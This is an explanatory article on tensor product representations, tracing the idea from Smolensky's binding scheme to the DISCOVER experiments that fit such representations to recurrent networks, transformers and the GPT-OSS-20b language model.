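# Do large language models reason about relations using tensor products?

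## Relations, binding and the tensor product

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or a statement about two people, as a single vector (an ordered list of numbers). The method multiplies a vector for each item by a vector for the item's position and adds up the products. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced it in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and developed it in detail in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Large language models handle sentences, arithmetic and computer code well, and some researchers think that these models have learned such representations without anyone building them in. Others think that the models track relations in some other way, or have no general method for doing so.

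Relational reasoning is drawing conclusions that depend on which thing stands in which relation to which. "Ann is taller than Bob" implies that Bob is shorter than Ann. Together with "Bob is taller than Cal", it also implies that Ann is taller than Cal. Neither conclusion follows from knowing only that the text mentions Ann, Bob and height. Swapping the names in the first sentence reverses the first conclusion, and the second no longer follows. A system that reasons about relations therefore has to store more than a list of the things mentioned.

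### The binding problem

A neural network represents information as vectors, and the simplest way to combine two vectors into one is to add them. If Ann is the vector (2, 1) and Bob is (1, 3), their sum is (3, 4) whichever comes first. "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Ann" contain the same five words, so their word vectors have the same sum, and no later computation can recover from that sum which sentence it came from.

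Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which networks might combine vectors. They note that adding vectors gives the same sum for a duck perched on a capybara as for a capybara perched on a duck. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give examples of the same problem in arithmetic (4 − 7 and 7 − 4), logic ("if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P") and code (the order of arguments).

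A sum doesn't record binding, which is the pairing of a particular item with a particular position, attribute or relation. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of recording these pairings in a network, usually the brain, the binding problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that anyone who can think one thought can also think related thoughts, so that someone who can think that Ann is taller than Bob can also think that Bob is taller than Ann. They took this systematicity as evidence that thoughts have parts and a syntax. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network (then called a connectionist system) at the level of cognition, although a network might implement the symbols underneath.

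One way to preserve order is to give every combination of word and position its own vector, such as one for Ann-as-taller and another for Ann-as-shorter, and add those vectors. But 50,000 words in 20 positions would need a million vectors, and nothing a network learned about Ann in one position would carry over to the other. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way because it requires so many vectors. The tensor product is attractive because it builds the vector for each combination from reusable parts.

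### Fillers, roles and their products

Smolensky's scheme starts by splitting a structure into fillers and roles. A filler is an item, such as Ann, and a role is the position that it occupies, such as the taller one of a pair. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. To bind them, the scheme takes their tensor product, f ⊗ r, which for two vectors is the same thing as the outer product: a grid of numbers in which the entry in a given row and column is the filler's number for that row times the role's number for that column. The code for the whole structure is the sum over all its pairs:

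TPR = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Take Ann = (2, 1) and Bob = (1, 3) as before, and let the two roles be taller = (1, 0) and shorter = (1, 1). For "Ann is taller than Bob":

- Ann ⊗ taller has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0).
- Bob ⊗ shorter has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3).
- Their sum has the rows (3, 1) and (4, 3).

Those four numbers represent the entire statement. The first column combines contributions from both people, while the second comes from Bob alone because the vector for "taller" has zero as its second entry.

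Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. It needs, for each role, an unbinding vector u whose dot product with that role's own vector is 1 and with every other role vector is 0. (The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results.) For taller the unbinding vector is (1, −1), because (1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1 and (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. For shorter it is (0, 1). Multiplying the grid by an unbinding vector makes every term but one vanish:

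(Σ fⱼ ⊗ rⱼ) uᵢ = Σ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

With the numbers above, the vector (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2 from the first row and 4 − 3 = 1 from the second. The result is (2, 1), which is Ann. The vector (0, 1) gives the second column, (1, 3), which is Bob. Swapping the two people changes the grid and the answers, but not the plain sum of the fillers.

| Statement | Plain sum of fillers | Rows of the TPR | Unbinding taller | Unbinding shorter |
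|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Bob | (3, 4) | (3, 1), (4, 3) | (2, 1) = Ann | (1, 3) = Bob |
| Bob is taller than Ann | (3, 4) | (3, 2), (4, 1) | (1, 3) = Bob | (2, 1) = Ann |

The procedure also works in reverse, finding a role from a person. The vector (−0.2, 0.4) has a dot product of 1 with Bob and 0 with Ann. Applied to the rows of the first grid, it returns (1, 1), the role of the shorter one.

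Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A cruder method, which uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector, recovers the filler up to a scale factor if the role vectors are at right angles to one another. The role vectors in this example are not, so multiplying the first grid by taller = (1, 0) returns (3, 4), a mixture of Ann and Bob. Role vectors of N numbers allow at most N independent roles, and beyond that limit unbinding gradually becomes less accurate. With random role vectors, the number of bindings that fit before the expected interference equals the signal grows with the square root of N. By Smolensky's formula, that number is about forty for N = 1,000, an estimate he considers very conservative because errors of opposite sign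 partly cancel.

Two features of the definition matter for later claims about tensor products in trained networks. First, it is broad enough to include storing items in separate slots, though this is the least interesting kind of tensor product representation (TPR). If the role vectors had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the grid would have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and its two columns would simply be Ann and Bob. Second, the definition doesn't specify the roles. In the string "aba", the roles may be first, second and third, or they may be neighborhoods, so that "b" fills the role of standing between two a's. Smolensky considers both and finds that positions identify a single string completely, while neighborhoods suit the rules of pronunciation, which depend on adjacent sounds. Anyone looking for a TPR in a network therefore needs a hypothesis about the roles.

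### Fitting the code to a network's own vectors

A TPR is a grid whose size depends on the sizes of its filler and role vectors, and a trained network has vectors of a fixed length with axes of its own. Researchers who compare the two therefore use a linearly transformed TPR. They write the grid out as one long vector, multiply it by a fixed matrix W, and add a fixed offset b:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W and b are the same for every structure, so they cannot carry information about any particular one. The 1990 proposal did not include this step. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues added the matrix in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), when they fitted TPRs to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. They found that the matrix was necessary for the fits.

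The transformation changes the numbers in a vector but still allows a linear recipe to recover who is taller. Written out row by row, "Ann is taller than Bob" is (3, 1, 4, 3). Suppose W turns a vector (p, q, s, t) into (p + q, q, s − t, t), and b adds 1 to the second number. The result is (4, 2, 1, 3). The reversed statement, (3, 2, 4, 1), becomes (5, 3, 3, 1). Ann is hard to spot in either result by eye, but the same recipe finds the taller person in both. It takes the first number minus twice the second plus 2, followed by the third number. This gives (2, 1), the vector for Ann, in the first case and (1, 3), the vector for Bob, in the second. A neural network consists largely of such recipes, so it could extract the taller person from the transformed vector as easily as from the original.

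This holds as long as W does not map different structures to the same vector. At realistic sizes, W must map some different grids to the same vector, because the grid is larger than the model's vector. Filler and role vectors of 100 numbers each make a grid of 10,000, while the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined in 2026 have vectors of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. Unbinding can still succeed if the structures that occur fill only a small part of the space of possible grids.

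### Relations as third-order tensors

In the worked example the relation itself never appears as an item. It is split into two roles, taller and shorter. That is enough for one statement, and it breaks down when a single vector has to hold several. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, a study of the limits of human thinking, show this with two facts, that John loves Mary and that Tom loves Wendy. Adding up the four bindings of filler to role gives

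(John + Tom) ⊗ lover + (Mary + Wendy) ⊗ loved

and exactly the same total results if John loves Wendy and Tom loves Mary. Smolensky had already noticed the ambiguity in pairs of letters: "ab" and "cd", stored together by position, are indistinguishable from "ad" and "cb". Halford and colleagues press the point with a table of additions. Store 2 + 3 = 5, 4 + 5 = 9 and so on as bindings to the roles of first addend, second addend and sum, and before long every number fills every role. No question about a particular sum then has an answer.

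The form that Halford and colleagues prefer gives the relation a vector of its own and multiplies all the parts of a fact together:

loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary + loves ⊗ Tom ⊗ Wendy

Each term is a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices instead of the two in a grid. John and Mary are now factors of the same product, so they stay paired when other facts are added to the sum. The product also preserves their order because each position has its own index. Without the relation vector, for example, Ann ⊗ Bob has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3), while Bob ⊗ Ann has the rows (2, 1) and (6, 3). To find whom Ann is taller than, one applies the unbinding vector for Ann, (0.6, −0.2), to the first position of Ann ⊗ Bob, which gives (1, 3), the vector for Bob.

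This form suits inference over a set of facts. Halford and colleagues describe transitive inference as an operation on a table. If the table for "taller" has the entries (John, Mary) and (Mary, Tom), joining it to itself wherever the second person in one entry is the first person in another gives (John, Tom). Similarly, if the vectors for the three people have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the matrix John ⊗ Mary + Mary ⊗ Tom by itself gives exactly John ⊗ Tom. A code made of role bindings doesn't allow this step once the facts are in one sum, because the sum doesn't record which taller person went with which shorter one.

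The tensor product for a relation grows quickly with the number of things it relates. If every vector has 100 numbers, a relation between two things takes a million numbers and a relation among four takes ten billion, whereas binding fillers to roles takes 10,000 however many roles there are. Halford and colleagues connect this growth with their estimate that people can process about one four-place relation at a time. They also consider keeping the role bindings and tagging each fact with an index, which seems to need fewer numbers. They object that the index doesn't indicate what the fact contains, so a search may have to go through every fact, and that the tag adds another factor to the product.

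Role bindings are thus the natural choice for representing one structure at a time when its positions are clearly different, as in a sentence, a list or an arithmetic expression. The third-order form is natural when many facts share a relation and have to be kept separate. Smolensky treats "a is to the left of b" as the filler a in the role "left of b", and then splits that role into left-of and b. The result is a product of the same three vectors that the relational form uses, so Halford's code is mathematically a TPR whose roles are themselves bindings. The difference still matters for claims about a trained network, because a vector that separates the subject of a sentence from its object may not be able to hold ten facts about height without mixing them up.

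### What Smolensky wanted the scheme for

Smolensky began the work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His practical aim was to give neural network models of language a better representation than the usual one of the 1980s, in which each position in a structure had its own pool of units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time through seven separate pools. Smolensky showed that nearly all such designs were special cases of the tensor product, and that the general case let positions share units and let similar positions have similar vectors. It also turned operations on symbols into simple arithmetic. For example, taking the left or right branch of a tree requires only one matrix multiplication. He hoped to keep the strengths of symbols without making the network imitate a computer program step by step.

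Smolensky also answered an objection from fellow connectionists, who argued that a child learns to represent sentences without instruction, so a network with the right learning rule should do the same, and theorists need not design anything. Smolensky replied that the learning rules of 1990 seemed too weak for that. Even if such learning became feasible "at some future point", somebody would still have to explain how the trained network represents a sentence, and merely observing brains, or even far simpler trained networks, had proved "woefully inadequate". Smolensky expected the explanation to need this kind of analysis. This makes it natural to ask whether networks arrive at tensor products unaided, though Smolensky did not predict that they would. McCoy and colleagues, a group that includes Smolensky, quote the passage when they discuss how their own attempt to answer the question relates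 to earlier work.

### Transformers and the tools for looking inside them

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates all of them. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. For the input "Dogs jump." each layer typically produces three activations, one for each word and one for the period. In language models, an activation can usually draw only on its own token and earlier ones. In "Ann is taller than Bob." the activation at "Ann" therefore cannot contain anything about Bob, but the activation at the period can contain the whole relation.

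Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's activation into three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The layer takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, and converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the current token's activation. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small network to each token separately.

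Given the input "Ann is taller than Bob. The shorter one is", if the query at the last token matches the key at "Bob", a head can copy Bob's value forward and the model can answer. The binding problem recurs here because the key has to reflect Bob's place in the relation as well as his name. A key that held only the name would match just as well after "Bob is taller than Ann", where Bob is the wrong answer. No step in this procedure explicitly forms the outer product of a filler vector and a role vector, and McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that one does. Their hypothesis is about the form of the resulting activations.

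Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, often start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts are directions that add up. Wattenberg and Viégas write it as

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where x is an activation, each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature, such as "mentions a duck", and aᵢ is the strength of that feature. There may be many more features than the vector has numbers. If only a few are present at a time and their directions are nearly at right angles, the dot product of x with vᵢ recovers aᵢ approximately. The hypothesis has a good deal of evidence behind it, and in its simplest form it is the plain sum that loses track of who is taller. A TPR is compatible with the formula, however. The grid for Ann in the taller role is a vector like any other once it is written out in a line, and the code for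 the statement is a sum of two such vectors. What divides the two pictures is whether the direction for Ann-as-taller is a unit of its own or the product of an Ann vector and a taller vector that also turn up elsewhere.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from activations. To look for the height relation, a researcher would collect activations from many sentences about Ann and Bob, label each by who is taller, and find the direction whose dot product with the activations best predicts the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, a linear operation can extract the information from the activations, but the model may not use it. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting a model's behavior differed from the best direction for changing it. They suggest this could happen if a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous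 token's vector to the current one. The same concept would then be present along two directions, and the probe might find the one that has less effect on the next word.

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Steering adds a vector for some property. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the network had on another input. For example, one might run a model on "Ann is taller than Bob" and on "Bob is taller than Ann", copy the activation at the final token of the second sentence into the first run, and then ask who is taller. If the answer switches from Ann to Bob, that activation carried the order of the two people and the later computation relied on it. But patching replaces the whole activation, so the result would be the same if the vector inside were an arbitrary code for the entire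 sentence. A test for tensor products has to change only part of the activation. The researcher would subtract the transformed product for Bob in the shorter role, add the one for Cal in the same role, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model now answers as though the text had said that Ann is taller than Cal.

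## The view that models encode structure as tensor products

McCoy and colleagues have made edits of this kind in language models and in much smaller networks. In their August 2026 paper, they make the fullest case that standard neural networks learn linearly transformed TPRs. To test this, they replace a network's vectors with the output of a fitted formula and count how often the network still answers correctly. They then change single terms of the formula, and finally apply it to filler-role combinations that were not used to fit it.

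### How DISCOVER works

The group calls its method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". The clearest example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder condenses the letters into a vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the output from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set. The vector must therefore encode which letters occurred and where. DISCOVER tests a hypothesis about how it encodes them.

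The researcher first chooses a role scheme. The letters are the fillers, but their roles could be many things. The group tried five schemes, which treat the list Q M Z C as follows:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-way | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
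| Neighbors | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

A two-way position counts the letters on each side, so (1, 2) means one letter before and two after. The bag of words puts every letter in the same role. It is the null hypothesis because it records which letters occurred but not their order.

The next step is the fit. Each letter and each role gets a vector of 20 numbers, so the TPR of a list is a grid of 400, which the matrix W and the offset b convert into 64. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the squared error, the average over the training lists of

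‖E − (W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b)‖²

where E is the encoder's own vector for the list. The network itself stays as it was, and the fit uses only its vectors, not its outputs.

The researcher then removes the encoder and feeds the fitted vector to the original decoder without further training. The approximation accuracy is the proportion of lists in a test set for which the decoder produces the whole output correctly.

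Two-way roles gave an accuracy of at least 99.98% in each of the ten copies of the reversing network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, left-to-right roles did poorly, and the bag of words failed. The difference between the two directions makes sense because the network outputs the last input letter first.

None of this was bound to happen. A neural network can in principle compute almost any function of its input, while a TPR with a given role scheme has to obey strict rules. With left-to-right roles, for instance,

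TPR(Q M Z) − TPR(Q S) + TPR(V S) = TPR(V M Z)

because the terms for Q in first place and S in second place cancel. If a network's vectors do not follow this pattern, no choice of filler vectors, role vectors and W can make a left-to-right TPR match them. The poor result for left-to-right roles shows that even a sensible scheme can fail.

A good result, however, doesn't identify the network's exact roles. Two-way positions include left-to-right positions, so a fit can ignore the count from the right by giving (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) the same vector. The formula has to include whatever the decoder needs, but it may also allow distinctions the network never makes. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether networks use some TPR, not exactly which one.

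### Recurrent networks and learned roles

McCoy and colleagues first applied the method in 2018, to recurrent networks that handled lists of digits. They trained networks on four tasks and replaced the encoder with TPRs under six role schemes, including one that assigned each digit a place in a tree. The table gives the proportion of outputs that were still correct, averaged over five copies of each network.

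| Task | Left to right | Right to left | Two-way | Neighbors | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The best roles depend on the task. Sorting is a useful control because the order of the input doesn't affect the answer, and there the bag of words does almost as well as any other scheme. These networks seem to have recorded order mainly when the task required it.

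Some of the 2018 results were less favorable. One type of recurrent network, with separate halves that read and write in opposite directions, matched none of the six schemes, though it also copied only 83% of lists correctly. The results for real sentences were even weaker. The team fitted TPRs to four sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector, and the bag of words came close to the structured schemes on most measures. One of the encoders, SPINN, reads sentences through their parse trees. When a classifier judged whether one sentence implies another, it gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for SPINN's own vector in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58% with a bag of words. On three other tasks, the averages were 76% with tree roles and 74% with a bag of words. The researchers suggested that the encoders' training had rarely required them to use sentence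 structure.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, removed the need to guess the roles. They studied a recurrent network that translates commands into actions; for example, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. The network was right 98.47% of the time. When they replaced its encoder with hand-made role schemes, accuracy fell to 44% with neighbor roles and below 11% with the others. They then trained a second network to learn 50 role vectors and pick one for each word, which raised accuracy to 94.83%.

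The learned roles were interpretable. Role 30 applied only to the word "and", while role 17 occurred only in commands that contained "after". Role 8 applied to the last word before "after", where "twice" or "thrice" appears if the command has one. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for assigning the roles using only the training commands, and the rules predicted the roles exactly in 98.7% of the test commands. This result weakens the suspicion that DISCOVER can find only the structure the experimenter specified, although a learned role scheme has more freedom to fit the representations than a fixed one.

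Soulos and colleagues left out transformers because their method needed a single vector for each sentence, and a transformer uses many. They mention a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah that avoided this problem in BERT, an early transformer, by using the vector of a special token that stands for the whole input. Positions in a tree fitted that vector better than positions counted from either end of the sentence.

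### Four kinds of network

In the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues used short lists again, this time of letters, to check whether the earlier success was limited to recurrent networks. They trained four architectures to copy, reverse and interleave the lists. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The architectures were a recurrent network, a standard transformer, a "bottleneck" transformer and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes all the letters at once through a plain stack of layers.

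They invented the bottleneck transformer. A standard transformer encoder produces a vector for each letter, and its decoder can use all of them, so each vector may need to encode only one letter and its position. Such a network could solve the tasks without encoding a whole structure in any one vector. In the bottleneck transformer, the decoder can use only the vector at the first letter, so that vector has to encode the whole list.

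With ten copies of each network and five role schemes, the experiment took 600 fits. Two-way roles worked in all twelve combinations of architecture and task, averaging 0.973 for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other eleven. The bag of words always fit poorly on these tasks. When the researchers trained the same architectures to sort letters alphabetically, the bag of words fit reasonably well, as it had in 2018. Sorting also produced the weakest fits overall. The best scheme for the standard transformer reached only 0.871, so that network may use roles that nobody tried, or may follow the TPR form only roughly.

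More roles mean more adjustable numbers, so the winning scheme may have won simply because it was the most flexible. The neighbor scheme tests this. Lists of up to six letters have 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 two-way positions, whereas 26 letters and a boundary mark allow 27 × 27 = 729 pairs of neighbors. The 729 neighbor roles did worse than the 21 positional ones in every combination. This may be partly because neighbor roles confuse a few lists, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A, which contain exactly the same pairs of letter and neighbors. But neither the number of roles nor this kind of confusion can explain why accuracy often differed greatly between the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes, which have six roles each and both identify every list.

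### Language models at the end of a sentence

McCoy and colleagues next examined seven language models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They used the vector at the final period because it is the first that can represent the whole sentence, and took it from five layers of each model, spread from the first to the last.

A language model has no separate decoder to receive the fitted vector, so the researchers built one. For each model and layer, they trained a six-layer transformer, which they call a period-unpacking model, to write out the preceding text from the period's vector alone. This also tests whether the vector contains the text. The transformer reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly at every layer of every model. It typically reproduced exactly more than 85% of lists of three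 to five nouns and more than half of a set of complex sentences with structures such as relative clauses and passives.

DISCOVER then supplied fitted vectors in place of the real ones:

- For the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect accuracy. Any of the 80 nouns could be subject or object, so the fitted vectors had to distinguish "The spy helped the poet" from "The poet helped the spy".
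- For the lists, two-way positions did about as well as the models' own vectors. An alternative scheme gave each noun the preceding noun as its role. It did much worse, although it had 301 roles against 12 and could identify every list.
- For the complex sentences, two-way positions again gave a strong fit. They clearly beat syntactic roles, which described each word by its path through the grammatical structure of the sentence.

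The last result surprised the researchers because earlier work had found a good deal of syntax in language models. Perhaps the unpacking model favored word order because its task was to write the words in order. To test this, they trained new unpacking models on the same fitted vectors to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Two-way positions still performed best. This suggests that the period's vector mainly records a string of words, and that a system that needs the grammar can work it out from the string. This is a kind of binding, but it leaves who did what to whom implicit whenever sentence structure varies.

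Approximation accuracy measures whether the fit retains the information a decoder needs, not how much of the vector it explains. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) reports how much of the variation in the vectors the fit explains for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." With three roles, the fit explained more than 90% of the variation for three models designed to represent whole texts, but only above 60% for the period vectors of three ordinary language models. A formula can therefore capture everything needed to reconstruct the sentence while leaving a sizable part of the vector unexplained. On small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, the same method explained 94% of the variation, and replacing the encoder preserved 99.97% of the outputs.

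### Replacing the inputs of GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues point out a weakness in the period experiments. A newly trained system read the fitted vectors, so its success doesn't show that the language model reads them the same way. For their largest experiment, they therefore put the fitted vectors back into a language model and let it finish the task. They analyzed only one model, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, because the work took about 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

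The six tasks come from four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** evaluate an expression such as 7 + −6 * 3.
- **Logic:** read two premises of a syllogism and pick the first of four listed conclusions that follows.
- **Code:** predict the result of a short Python program that defines two functions and two lists of letters, then applies one of the functions to one of the lists.
- **Language:** turn an active sentence into the passive, a past-tense sentence into the present, or a statement into a question.

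GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and more than 96% on every other task. Several of the tasks require relational information. For example, putting "The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the lawyer" into the present tense requires finding the subject of each verb, because English verbs agree with their subjects in the present but not in the past.

The model produces a vector for every token at each of 25 layers, counting the initial word vectors as a layer. The researchers fitted a separate formula for each layer and used it to replace all the input vectors that varied between problems. They kept the original vectors for the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt, which are the same for every problem. The model then generated its answer in the usual way, using the fitted vectors in place of its own.

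This required a hypothesis about what every single token records. The researchers compared five, which differ in whether a token's vector contains only that token or everything so far, and in whether the roles are general or specific to the task. For the token "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", they are:

| Hypothesis | Contents of the vector at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
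| Two-way, this token only | "helped" at (2, 0) |
| Two-way, all tokens so far | "The" at (0, 2), "spy" at (1, 1), "helped" at (2, 0) |
| Task-specific, this token only | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | "The" as subject article, "spy" as subject noun and "helped" as verb, each paired with the position "verb" |

In the last scheme, a role combines the position of the recorded word with the position of the token that records it. "Spy" therefore has a different role when recorded at the verb than when recorded at the object. This allows the scheme to record an adjective, for instance, strongly at the noun it describes and weakly at an unrelated noun.

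The last scheme gave the best results on all six tasks. Its average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the unaltered model's, with the largest loss in arithmetic. Since it did better than the schemes that put a single pair in each vector, GPT-OSS appears to combine several pairs at each token. The number of roles does not fully explain the result, because the last scheme had fewer roles than the two-way scheme in the syllogisms (1,772 against 1,956), although it had more in the other five tasks.

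The syllogisms are the clearest case of drawing conclusions from relations. Each problem contains six statements of similar form, two premises and four candidate conclusions, so using only "subject" and "predicate" as roles would mix them up, as Halford and colleagues described. The researchers avoided this by specifying the statement in each role, as in "predicate noun of the second premise". This in effect tags each fact with an index, the alternative to third-order tensors that Halford's group had considered and criticized. It evidently suffices for six statements in fixed places.

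The figures measure how often the altered model answered correctly, not how often it agreed with the original model, so they do not show whether it made the same mistakes on the 24% of syllogisms that GPT-OSS got wrong. The researchers also built a fair amount of their own analysis into the role schemes. In arithmetic, a role includes the operators that have appeared so far, because these determine which operation comes first. In the language tasks, a hand-written parser assigns every word its grammatical position. The formula therefore receives input that is already parsed, while the model has to parse the input itself.

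### Changing one filler or one role

Replacing whole vectors tests the formula as a whole. The group's next experiments test its parts by exchanging one transformed product for another. For the third letter of a list, the edit is:

vector(Q M Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third) ≈ vector(Q M U)

The vector on the left comes from the network, and the two products come from the fitted formula. The offset b does not appear because the edit leaves it unchanged. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique and called it constituent surgery. In their command-following network, they subtracted the product for "opposite" from the vector for "jump opposite left" and added the one for "around". The network's output changed from two left turns and a jump to a series of turns and jumps. Unlike activation patching, which takes values from another run, constituent surgery computes the change from the formula.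 The change affects every number in the vector.

On letter lists, these edits worked almost perfectly in all three architectures that use a single vector. On the language models' period vectors, they worked nearly as well as the unpacking model did on unedited vectors. GPT-OSS is harder to edit because, by hypothesis, each word leaves traces in all later tokens. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers subtract "spy" from the vector at each token from "spy" to the end of the input, using that token's two-part role, and do this at every layer.

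Editing a filler changes which item occupies a position. Given −2 + 3 * −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. Replacing 3 with 8 in the vectors should change the answer to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Editing a role moves an existing item to another position. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtract "polite" as an adjective of the object and add it as an adjective of the subject. The model should then carry out its task as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, moving an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time.

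McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 0.903. These are some of the individual results:

| Task | Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Code | Change a letter in a list | 0.99 |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats a list | 1.00 |
| Code | Change which function the program calls | 0.95 |
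| Code | Change which list the function receives | 0.96 |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 0.950 |
| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

Most of these are above the overall average, so the remaining kinds must have scored lower on average. The edits to the code are still impressive, since one substitution can alter much of the output. Moving a relative clause takes many substitutions at once. In the researchers' example, the verb inside the clause also had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new subject, and the model made that change itself. The researchers take the shortfall from 1.0 as a sign that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic.

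The researchers also repeated the edits on only the target word's own token. These local edits worked almost as well as the full ones for fillers, but much worse for roles. GPT-OSS seems to keep a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about its place in the structure over the tokens that follow. This contrast is some of the paper's best evidence that relational information exists in several places at once, because an edit that ignores the other places often fails.

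Moving a word in a sentence also changes its place in the string, so the role edits might have adjusted a mere position number. GPT-OSS does not add position vectors to its input, as the first transformers did, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. To test the rest, the researchers compared pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
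- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both, "popular" moves from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical moves differ. The first goes from a phrase attached to the subject to the direct object, and the second from the direct object to a phrase attached to it. Edits applied to the right sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time. If only position in the string mattered, edits applied to the wrong sentence would work equally well, but they succeeded at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases, as here, and 0 to 61% of the time with relative clauses. The edits are clearly sensitive to grammar, though in some constructions position in the string seems to account for a good part of their effect.

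### Combinations the formula has never seen

All the results so far are also compatible with a code that gives each combination of filler and role its own unrelated vector and adds these vectors up. DISCOVER could match such a code by giving each filler and each role its own vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The product of a filler vector and a role vector is then a grid with a single 1, in a different cell for each combination, and W can map each cell to any vector. Edits would also work, because subtracting one combination's vector and adding another's only requires the code to be a sum.

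To distinguish this code from a TPR, the researchers withheld some pairs of filler and role when fitting the formula. In one experiment, no list in the fitting data had C in third place, though C occurred elsewhere and other letters occurred third. The formula then had to produce the vector for such a list. If the network builds its vectors from reusable parts, the formula can combine what it has learned about C with what it has learned about third place. If every combination has an unrelated vector, the fitting data contain no information about the missing one. The network itself had seen all the combinations in training, so the experiment tests whether its code is regular, not whether it can handle new combinations.

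McCoy and colleagues compare the results with the best score that was possible without reusable parts. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the formula has never encountered A first, C third or D fourth. It can place M, Q and W with confidence. That leaves three letters and three empty places, which allow 3! = 6 arrangements, only one of them correct. With n unfamiliar pairs the baseline is

1/n!

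or 1/2 for two pairs, 1/6 for three, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. For a single pair it is 1, since the one letter left over must go in the one empty place, so only examples with several unfamiliar pairs are informative. The baseline is generous. It assumes that the decoder can still tell which letters are present even when their places are unknown.

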